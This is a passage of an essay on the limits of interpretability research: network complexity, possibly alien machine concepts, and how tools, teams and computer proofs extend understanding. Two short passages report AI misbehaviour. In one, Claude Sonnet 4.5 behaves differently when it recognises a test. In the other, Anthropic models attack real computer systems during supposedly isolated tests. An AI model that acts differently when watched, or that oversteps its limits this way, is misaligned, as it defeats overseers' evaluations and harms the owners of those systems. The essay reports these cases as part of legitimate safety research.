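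The two networks produced practically identical pictures but represented them differently. In the Picbreeder skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained version, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call such a network fractured, because it stores one idea, such as the symmetry of the skull, in disconnected pieces. They also call it entangled, because it mixes ideas that ought to be separate.

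This is good evidence that training can produce a complicated network for a task that a simple one could do. It is weaker evidence about language models, since a network that learns a single picture gains little from storing anything in reusable form. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to large models. If they are right, people who study trained networks may be searching for an order that these networks lack but would have had if they had been built differently.

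### Stuck at 432 weights

Some striking recent evidence comes from networks small enough to print on one page. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The center's researchers have spent the longest studying the ones that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it fully? |
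|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

Under ARC's strict standard for full understanding, an explanation must derive the network's accuracy from its weights, without trying examples, and must not rely on too many coincidences. For the smallest network, the explanation needs the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four to come out right, which counts as 14 bits of coincidence. Four more comparisons add 4 bits, and two pairs of numbers that have to be equal to within one part in 2,048 add 22, for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks training had to do about that much work to find such weights, so nothing is left to explain.

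The network has 432 weights, far too many to check case by case, so the researchers looked for features. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. Several of these track the largest number seen so far with one number left out, which is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the one they built. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and small errors in the explanation build up.

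As with Wolfram's grid, people can understand a method for doing the task, but the trained network doesn't obviously use it. Those who think trained networks are simple underneath can reply that ARC's standard is stricter than most purposes require, and that someone may yet find a description of the remaining neurons. But a language model can easily do this task, so nobody can claim to understand a language model completely while this network of 432 weights is not fully understood. ARC hopes that its collection will either help researchers fully understand such networks or help them "reckon with the magnitude of the challenge".

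### The pragmatic turn

Results like these have changed what some researchers are trying to do. The Google DeepMind team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and in a December statement it gave up complete reverse-engineering as a goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier worked out how the network does clock arithmetic, argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for research that people can check on today's models and connect to a specific safety goal. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarized Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

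The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at telling when it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, bad behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find that direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers were able to repair a broken test while understanding very little of what was going on in the model.

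Google DeepMind describes networks as having some legible structure plus "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". The team thinks the successes so far come from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. If so, each hypothesis is right about part of the network. The team adds that its change of plan doesn't depend on this view, because it wants results within about ten years. Someone with more time could accept all its evidence and keep to the original plan.

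Critics think the team's goals are too modest. One commenter on the statement doubted that people make great discoveries by working out in advance what they will be useful for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao objects that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. The team answers the charge of giving up with "Maybe?", because it has given up on the complete account but still aims to make AI safe.

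Researchers also disagree about how much interpretability research has achieved. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it has produced roughly nothing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford website, calls a similar complaint unfair. It points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining networks to find a better image classifier, and that later discoveries about how language models work internally led to better designs. None of these improvements required anyone to understand a whole network, so both sides could be right, the post about improving networks and Hendrycks and Hiscott about understanding whole ones.

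### Getting by without a short theory

If networks are genuinely complex, explaining one can't mean reducing it to a few principles. Biologists have long accepted something similar. Natural selection explains why animals have kidneys, but a medical student still has to learn how a kidney works, and nobody thinks biology has failed because it requires so much detail.

Meteorology is a less exact parallel because it has a short theory. The equations for moving air and heat fit on a page, but forecasters can't solve them without enormous calculations. Even so, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because averages such as pressure follow their own laws.

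Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study networks in the same way, from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that go with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The method has had some success, and the direction that revealed Claude's behaviour is a pattern of this kind. But nobody has yet found laws for these patterns that are as reliable as the laws for pressure. A pattern that stands for honesty in general also leaves out unusual cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise the explanations they want to replace for doing the same.

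People can easily mistake a partial explanation of a network for a complete one. The neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tested it on other text. A reader who sees only the graphs for Dallas and for 36 + 59 may conclude that researchers can explain Claude, even though their method gave them little insight into most prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining encourages learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. Biologists and meteorologists guard against this mistake by reporting how often their predictions fail, and researchers who study networks can do the same.

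Trust would also have to rest partly on testing, as it has in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years because experience had shown that it relieved pain, before John Vane discovered how in 1971. But unlike aspirin, a model that can tell when people are testing it may behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, in which case good results are not enough. Researchers discovered this by looking inside the model. So even people who never expect to understand a network fully have a reason to understand parts of it, and the most important parts may be those that could make the tests misleading.

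The belief that networks are genuinely complex can become an excuse to stop looking for a short description. Since nobody can prove in general that one doesn't exist, every failed search can seem to support the belief. In biology, for example, Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo in 1891, and each grew into a complete, though smaller, larva. He reasoned that no machine could be cut in half and still build the whole, and eventually concluded that living things must contain a nonmechanical force. Later biologists found the mechanical explanation he had ruled out, though it is long and has many parts. Cells signal to one another and switch genes on and off, so each can adjust to what is missing.

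People can believe that networks are complex without making his mistake, as long as somebody keeps looking. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that reverse-engineering whole networks would succeed with more time and investment, and that the attempt should continue as "one bet among several".

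## Do networks use concepts that people cannot grasp?

A network might be hard to understand only because, like a phone book, it contains more than people have the time and memory to take in. But it might also rely on an alien concept, a distinction simple enough for the network to represent with a single feature but that people could not grasp however long they studied it. A network's complexity does not determine whether it contains alien concepts.

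*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a feature that people could misunderstand. The feature is active for five things: a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late step that changes a program's result, and a picture whose most striking object turns out to be part of the background. A person would probably label it "overturned expectation", but it might follow a more exact rule for which people have no concept, and so be inactive for the punchline of a joke and active for something that surprises nobody. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim to have found a real feature of this kind.

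A concept would be alien if no definition, of any length, would let people understand it. Such a concept could still be defined, because a network's weights, together with the instructions for using them, exactly define every distinction the network draws.

### Concepts outside the overlap

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a machine's concepts, $C_M$, and a person's concepts, $C_H$, as overlapping circles. Many of the machine's concepts outside the overlap may be easy to learn, as adding with clock hands is. Alien concepts are a smaller group within that region,

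$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H,$$

made up of the concepts that the machine's computation depends on and that no explanation could get across.

If networks mostly used concepts that people cannot grasp, mechanistic interpretability could not succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think the field needs some version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism to be true. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and its weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form, but ask philosophers and computer scientists to make both precise and then prove or refute them.

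The weak form is easier to believe, but it may not be enough. One proposed measure of "most" is the share of variation an explanation accounts for, which can be high even if the explanation misses a rare but dangerous case. Both forms also cover only systems "within some explanatory complexity class", and nobody has defined that class. If it contained only the systems that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition.

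Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs. Explanations of very different lengths could meet this standard. "Drop the minus sign" explains a small network of sixteen weights in four words. If explanations grew as the square root of the number of weights, Mistral Large 4 would need about a million words, or some 70 hours of reading. If they grew as the number of weights divided by its base-2 logarithm, the small network would still need four words, but Mistral Large 4 would need 26 billion, which would take about 200 years to read without a break. So even a network with no alien concepts could need an explanation too long for anyone to read.

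### Patterns without names

Pierucci and colleagues use sperm whales to illustrate the difference between identifying a representation and interpreting it. The whales vary the rhythm and tempo of their clicks and sometimes add extra ones, depending on context. Researchers can reliably pick out these patterns but don't know what most of them are for. In a network, researchers have identified a pattern when they can locate it, reproduce it, and change the network's behaviour by altering it. To interpret the pattern, they must also say what it represents.

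They can therefore establish that a network uses a pattern before anyone knows what it means. Suppose that $Z$ is the strength of the pattern and $Y$ is something measurable about the output. Researchers raise the strength from $z$ to $z + \delta$ and check whether

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z+\delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z)),$$

where "do" means that they set the value themselves instead of waiting for an input that produces it. They should compare the result with changes of the same size in random directions, because a hard enough push in any direction will disrupt a network. They should also look for patterns in one set of data and test them on another, since anyone who tries thousands of patterns and outcomes will find some striking matches by luck.

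A feature could control an outcome as odd as the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter *a*. Such a feature would be bizarre, but people could still understand it, because the previous sentence describes it completely.

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for any distinction that a model uses and that has no adequate counterpart among human concepts. This category is broader than that of alien concepts, because it includes distinctions for which people might later acquire the concept. Pierucci and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually understand some xeno-representations.

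Nobody has yet reported many concepts in networks that people cannot grasp, and Pierucci and colleagues think the usual methods partly explain this. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to detect a property in a network's activations, using examples that people have labelled. They also compare activations on two sets of prompts chosen to differ in some way, such as honest and dishonest answers, or compare each neuron with a fixed list of objects, materials and colours. Researchers who search with human labels will mostly find human concepts. The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated a similar problem with a story about a scientist who casts a net with two-inch holes, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

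Sparse autoencoders are a partial exception because they build their dictionaries without labels. But researchers commonly judge a dictionary by whether people can label its entries, and those labels can be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which sparse autoencoder features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network did.

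Despite the bias in these methods, models do use some of the human concepts that researchers have found. When researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, for example, models refused much less often. But because of the bias, the fact that researchers keep finding familiar concepts is weaker evidence that there are few unfamiliar ones. The bias isn't evidence that unfamiliar concepts exist, and there is some reason to expect a language model's concepts to be mostly human, because it learns from human writing.

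### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the possible properties of a network's internal state outnumber descriptions. They treat each property as the set of states that have it. If activations can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, and by a theorem of Georg Cantor there are always more sets of states than states. Every description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be arranged in a single endless list. The sets of states can't be listed this way, so some properties must have no description.

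The proof is correct, but it applies to almost anything. The height of the mercury in a thermometer also varies continuously, so there are more sets of heights than descriptions of them, but that is no reason to think thermometers have concepts that people cannot grasp.

Real networks also store numbers with limited precision. At two bytes each, the four activations in Fel's absolute-value network can take $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, combinations of values, which gives $2^{2^{64}}$ possible properties. Each property can be described by listing the combinations that have it, but the list could fill a million hard drives like the one that holds Mistral Large 4. The network uses hardly any of these properties. Its whole method depends on how far each of two numbers lies above or below zero. The number of possible properties therefore doesn't show which ones a trained network uses.

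A more basic problem is that the argument concerns only properties with no description, and no actual network could use those. A network can use a distinction only by computing it, and its weights are a finite description of that computation. Since Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as description, any alien concepts a network uses must have a description.

Pierucci and colleagues concede that a model represents only a small selection of all possible properties, and that only experiments can show whether any of those selected lie beyond human concepts. They also appeal to theorems showing that networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. These theorems do not settle the question either, because they are about what some choice of weights could do, and training makes one particular choice.

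### The rat in the prime-number maze

Philosophers disagreed about whether there are ideas people cannot grasp long before the question came up for neural networks. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form a concept of that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist and affect them. McGinn argued that human minds also evolved with particular strengths and limits, so we should expect to be closed to some things too. He thought one of them was the property of the brain that produces consciousness.

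The linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of rats, which can learn to run many kinds of maze but not one in which they must turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). More time and a better memory for turns wouldn't help much, because a rat has no way to form the idea of a prime number. A person can learn the rule in a minute. An alien concept would be one that people, like the rat with prime numbers, have no way to form.

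In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. A simple calculator can do only certain tasks, but any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks that human thought crossed a similar threshold. He grants that a more advanced mind could be faster or have a larger memory, but argues that people can make up for both with machines. He considers the claim that other minds could understand things forever closed to us no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

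The comparison with computers doesn't settle whether people can grasp every concept, because a person can carry out a program without understanding it, as the patient reader of Mistral Large 4's weights does. Deutsch therefore needs a further claim, that the ability to create and follow explanations is also universal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose principle is closely modelled on his, leave that claim for others to define and prove. It has some historical support, since people now work with infinite sets and quantum mechanics, which evolution did not prepare them for. But these examples don't show that people can learn everything.

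McGinn's argument also has a weakness, because people, unlike rats, can write things down, teach courses and invent notations. Evolution may well have limited the concepts that come to people naturally, but it is less clear that it has limited the concepts they can build from those over centuries.

Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a lesser intelligence can't fully comprehend a greater one. He points out that parents give young children a simplified or false answer when asked where babies come from, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human to be wider than the gap between parent and child. But a child who can't follow the full answer at four can usually follow it at fourteen. The example is evidence of permanent limits only if adults can't outgrow their limits as young children do, which is the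 question at issue.

He also argues that people could never fully understand some other minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have many more. There aren't enough human states to match each of theirs with a different one. His conclusion would be true if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states, but it doesn't. A long enough row of light switches has more possible states than a human brain, but it is still easy to understand.

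A third argument comes from the theory of computation, where some machines are provably unable to do what others can. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether brackets match in every expression, because deep enough nesting will exceed its memory. A machine that can keep adding to a stack of notes can do it. But people can add notes too, and Yampolskiy accepts that with infinite time they would be in the same class as the machines he has in mind. He claims that they will fall short in practice. That is again a limit of time and memory, so it gives no reason to believe there are concepts that people with plenty of both could not grasp.

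### Teaching chess to grandmasters

Games are a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach those concepts to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

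The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for directions in its activations along which the preferred lines scored higher, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it could be taught to another network. To test this, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept strongly, and checked whether that version became better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that patterns from human games could explain just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

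Each grandmaster first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions based on several concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's choices for those positions. Finally, the grandmasters tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each test contained only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

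This is still the best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine that had no human teacher. The grandmasters were given only examples, with no explanation in words, and they improved after a short session. This result fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's suggestion that people can learn much of what lies outside the overlap.

This result is weaker evidence that AlphaZero has no concepts people cannot grasp. The first filter removed the great majority of the candidate concepts, and nobody tried to teach those to people. An average over several concepts could also hide one that no grandmaster learned. And a grandmaster could choose the same moves as AlphaZero without having the same concept. For example, a grandmaster might notice from the examples that AlphaZero gives up material more readily than people do, and so find its move for a reason that plays no part in AlphaZero's calculation.

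### New words for machine concepts

If machines have concepts that people lack, people also have no words for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers should invent those words. They see interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, which have different concepts. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

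To show how this could work, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. The model first turns each word into a list of numbers. They trained only the lists for the new words and left every other weight unchanged, so the new words had to work with what the model had already learned. One word let users control the length of the model's answers. Another made the answers more varied when users asked the same question repeatedly.

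These experiments taught a machine words for length and variety, concepts that people already understood. Teaching people a word for a machine concept is harder, because nobody can teach a person a word by training one list of numbers. Unfamiliar terms also slow people down at first, as Lage and colleagues found.

In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain the new words. They tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations did. In a few cases the model gave a synonym that seemed to people unrelated to the concept but changed the model's behaviour in a similar way. People wouldn't guess the effect of such a synonym from its meaning, but they can learn it by experiment.

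People can also have a concept without having a word for it. As Pierucci and colleagues note, Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. English has one basic word for both, but English speakers can see the difference and can quickly learn the Russian words.

### How much survives translation into words

Two methods from 2026 measure how much of a model's internal activity can be expressed in ordinary language. An activation oracle answers a user's questions about activations, while a natural language autoencoder describes them without being asked a specific question. Pierucci and colleagues explain that one part of the autoencoder turns activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description has preserved.

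A poor score wouldn't prove that the activations contained an alien concept, because language isn't a compact way to record exact shapes and amounts. Nobody could draw a stranger's face accurately from a written description, for example, though a face isn't an alien concept. A good score wouldn't rule out alien concepts either. If training rewards only accurate rebuilding, the two parts could come to use phrases as a private code that looks like English but doesn't have its usual English meaning. Pierucci and colleagues cite a similar result from Lee, Cho and Kiela, who trained programs that could already communicate in human language together on a task that rewarded only success. The programs could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent it.

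Wes Gurnee and colleagues look for patterns of activity in a model that make particular words more likely later in its output. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The patterns it finds make up what they call J-space, the part of the model's activity that can affect what it says. They compare J-space to a workspace whose contents are available to the rest of the system.

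J-space separates what a model can report from what it can't, but people may still be able to understand activity outside it, since the limits of human understanding may be different. People balance on bicycles without being able to say how, yet physicists have explained in ordinary terms how a bicycle stays up. Similarly, a model might track how many brackets are open without being able to report it, even though any programmer would understand the concept.

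Models can also describe their situation wrongly when the relevant concepts are familiar. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its models had attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet, and didn't reliably stop when researchers made the evidence clearer. Anthropic warned against taking the written reasoning as proof of what the model believed. Pierucci and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a sign of an alien concept, since "simulation" and "real" are ordinary ideas. Researchers therefore can't find alien concepts just by asking a model to list the concepts it uses.

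### If all networks think alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different networks will come to represent the world in the same way as they improve. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on text both learn from data about the same world, so they may be converging on the same representation of it.

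Huh and colleagues used captioned photographs to test whether image networks and language models represent things similarly. For each photograph, they found the ten others that an image network represented most similarly. They then did this for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image networks, but the highest agreement was only about 16%. About 1% would be expected by chance among roughly a thousand photographs. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

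Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that model size had inflated some earlier measurements of similarity between networks. According to Pierucci and colleagues' summary, correcting for this left much less evidence that networks share an overall arrangement of what they represent, but they still tended to place the same things close together. Two networks might both place wolves near dogs, for example, but differ in how far they place dogs from trucks. Gröger and colleagues call the idea that networks share these close neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

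Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that if all neural systems learn the same concepts once they are large and capable enough, machines will have fewer and fewer concepts that people lack. This argument works only if human brains are among the systems that converge. Networks could agree with one another about a distinction that people don't draw, much as bees and many birds both see ultraviolet light that people can't. Pierucci and colleagues mention a more hopeful hypothesis, that features shared by many networks are also the most likely to match activity in human brains. Even if this is true of shared features on average, there could be exceptions.

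Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that networks must represent real features of the world, because their success would otherwise be a miracle. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same argument about scientific theories. Earth-centred astronomy weakens the argument, because it was successful for a long time despite being wrong. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that people can grasp every real feature of the world, which McGinn denies.

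People can have a concept by experiencing the thing directly or by knowing about it. They will never see ultraviolet light as a bee does, but they know its wavelengths, can photograph flowers in it and can predict what a bee will notice. If they could know as much about a network's unfamiliar concepts, it would be odd to say that they had failed to understand the network.

### Alien, or just not learned yet?

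Researchers need to show that an unexplained pattern represents something before they call it a concept. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a woman named Lucie who asks her bank why its network gave her a credit score of 550. She points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself, and that only the network as a whole assesses her. If the bank is right, Lucie has not failed to grasp a concept, because the neuron's output does not represent one.

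Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about some property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For instance, it should be possible to make the network mistake a cat for a dog by inserting the activations for a dog while it processes a picture of the cat.

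The last condition is hard to test for an alien concept. If nobody knows what a feature stands for, nobody can tell whether an unexpected activation is a misclassification or a correct classification under an unfamiliar rule. Researchers could partly address this by checking whether the activation fits the way the network normally groups its inputs. But until they know more, they may be unable to distinguish an alien concept from a feature that has effects without representing anything.

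Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that reappear across many prompts, affect the network's behaviour, and can't be labelled consistently by people. These are reasonable signs of a xeno-representation, but they are not enough to show that a concept is alien. The network that multiplied modulo 113 would probably have qualified before Nguyen reordered the numbers, even though people already had the missing idea, the discrete logarithm.

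Researchers can sometimes detect that a concept is missing before they know what it is. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and tracks their position by their distance to each pole. They expect one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. Then they dive into the ocean at the equator and find that both distances shrink by about 16 kilometres for every 10 kilometres of depth, measured along a sphere at the diver's own level. The two concepts now seem to contradict each other because the person lacks a third, depth.

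Parisini and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $Z_{12}$ measure how two known concepts are related in a network, and let $S_{13}$ and $S_{23}$ measure how each is related to an unnamed direction in its activations. The three are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{13}S_{23}).$$

For the diver, the two distances normally move in opposite directions, so the left side is negative. Both shrink with depth, so the right side, a product of two negatives, is positive. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, the score was significantly higher for the round Earth. It distinguished the two worlds only when the researchers gave more weight to directions that affected the network's answer.

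The flat-Earther can learn about depth in one conversation, so a gap of this kind isn't evidence of a concept that people cannot grasp. But researchers can use such gaps to decide where to look for one. The best way to find out whether people can grasp the missing concept is to try to teach it to them.

An experiment could reuse the chess study's method to look for concepts that people cannot grasp. Researchers would choose features that a second network learns easily from examples, which would show that the examples contain enough information. They would then give people the same examples, along with instruments, notes and months of practice, and ask them to predict when each feature will be active and what will happen if someone changes it. If people learned some features but remained at chance on others that were no harder for the network, the features they failed to learn would be serious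 candidates for such concepts. People might also learn to predict a feature without being able to say what it is, just as experts who sort day-old chicks by sex often can't explain how they do it. They would then have some grasp of the concept, though perhaps not enough to reason with it.

No experiment in teaching people a network's concept could prove that people cannot grasp it. If one person learned the concept, that would show that people can, but repeated failures might only mean that the teaching was poor or that learners needed ideas nobody has thought of yet. An experimenter can tell that rats cannot grasp prime numbers because the experimenter understands prime numbers. With a concept that no person could grasp, people would be in the rat's position, and would have to infer from their own repeated failures and the success of machines that there was something to understand.

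## Can tools and AI systems extend human understanding?

Unlike Chomsky's rats, which have only their own brains to solve the maze with, people can write notes, divide up work and build machines, so they may be able to grasp concepts that no unaided person could. These aids can help with a neural network in different ways. A diagram or a program may let one person follow more of the network. A team may divide it up so that each member understands a part and nobody understands the whole. Or a machine may produce a claim about the network that people accept without following the reasons. Any of these might be called "understanding the network", though the network may not have become intelligible to anyone.

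### What a notebook can do

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) object in *The end of science?* that McGinn and Chomsky consider only what a single brain can understand without help. Boudry et al. imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, notice that evolution has fitted human brains to slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but physicists now understand curved space-time with the help of mathematics, instruments and other physicists.

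Boudry and his co-authors also distinguish two kinds of access. People have representational access to something if they can describe it accurately, and imaginative access if they can grasp that description intuitively. For example, we can't picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, the way we picture a cube, but we can still work out how many edges it has. Joining the matching corners of two squares makes a cube, which has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Joining the matching corners of two cubes makes a tesseract, which has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

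In most sciences, an accurate description is hard to get. Researchers have an exact description of a neural network as soon as training ends, but they don't understand it. Quantum mechanics gives some hope that understanding can come with practice. Boudry and colleagues point out that a beginner has to calculate even trivial results, whereas an expert often knows what sort of answer to expect and senses when an answer is wrong. That is close to de Regt's standard of intelligibility, and experts reached it even though quantum mechanics is known for seeming incomprehensible.

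Paul Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, asked how people can evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he distinguished instruments that extend an existing ability, as a telescope extends sight, from those that convert something into a form people can take in, as a sonar screen turns echoes into a picture. A faster computer extends people's ability to do a network's arithmetic but doesn't explain the answer. Nguyen's reordering of the numbers modulo 113 was a conversion because it let people follow the method. An aid makes a network intelligible if a person using it can answer new questions about the network, such as what a change would do, without running the network again.

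Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that humans will never solve a problem. That person would have to show that no combination of aids, including ones not yet invented, could help. Nobody can show that, but it doesn't follow that the aids will work. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to appear as a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden stop, with each advance taking more effort than the last.

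A swamp can stop people too. Suppose a team explains half of what a network does in a year, and each further halving of the remainder takes twice as long as the one before. Progress never becomes impossible, but getting the unexplained part below a thousandth takes ten halvings, or

$$1+2+4+\dots+512 = 1{,}023 \text{ years.}$$

### When nobody holds the whole

Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say physicists understand it collectively. Dennett called this distributed comprehension. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* predicts something similar in mathematics, where the most sophisticated proofs may make full sense only to "a collective mind that relies heavily on AI tools".

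Dividing the work among many people would solve the problem of how long it takes to read a model's weights. If 33,000 people each read one weight a second without sleeping, they could finish Mistral Large 4 in a year. But neither the readers nor the group could then explain one of its answers, because no reader would have anything useful to tell the others. In physics, by contrast, a detector specialist can tell a statistician how often the detector mistakes one particle for another, and the statistician can use that figure without knowing any electronics.

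A group can understand a network together only if the network's parts have short summaries that people working on other parts can use. If networks have something like organs, as Olah hopes, a hundred specialists could each study one. The work is harder if the parts interact a great deal, because somebody has to know about each combination that matters, and a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

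I would say a team understands a network if it can predict the network's behaviour, say how a change would affect the network, and give reasons for its answers, even if no member could do all this alone.

An official who has to approve the network would still take most of what the team said on trust, but could ask any specialist for reasons, and the specialist would have them. When people trust a machine's output, there may be nobody who can give the reasons for it.

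### A map that needed a computer

For fifty years, mathematicians have argued about whether to accept proofs that rely on computers. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of the counties of England so that no two neighbours matched, and he wondered whether four would be enough for every map. Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that they would, with what they called "unprecedented use of computers".

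Part of the reasoning needs no computer. If some maps need five colours, then one with the fewest possible countries can't contain a country with only three neighbours. Shrinking such a country to a point would leave a map with one country fewer, so four colours would be enough for it. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for it. Four colours would then be enough for the original map, contradicting the assumption that it needs five.

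Every flat map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer, so a proof only has to deal with those few cases. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that seemed to cover them all. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that it couldn't contain any.

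The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read all of it and see that it holds. Mathematicians believed part of it because of a computer's output, much as a physicist believes the result of an experiment. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute with Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between experiments, which roughly show what result does occur, and proofs, which show what result must occur.

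Other philosophers replied that ordinary proofs depend on similar evidence, since anyone who does long multiplication on paper trusts that their pen hasn't slipped. Human checking isn't especially reliable either, as Kempe's argument showed. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus computer calculations. According to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on the proof but couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

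These replies make a convincing case that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy came from a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about it. Even after he and three colleagues had found a proof with only 633 arrangements, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood".

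Understanding why a result holds helps people extend it to other cases. For example, if four colours are available, a country with three neighbours can always be coloured differently from them, because they use at most three colours. Anyone who follows this argument can see that five colours are enough for a country with four neighbours. A list of 2,000 arrangements marked "impossible" doesn't show how to extend a result in this way, and neither does proving a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input.

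### Seven hundred manuscripts at once
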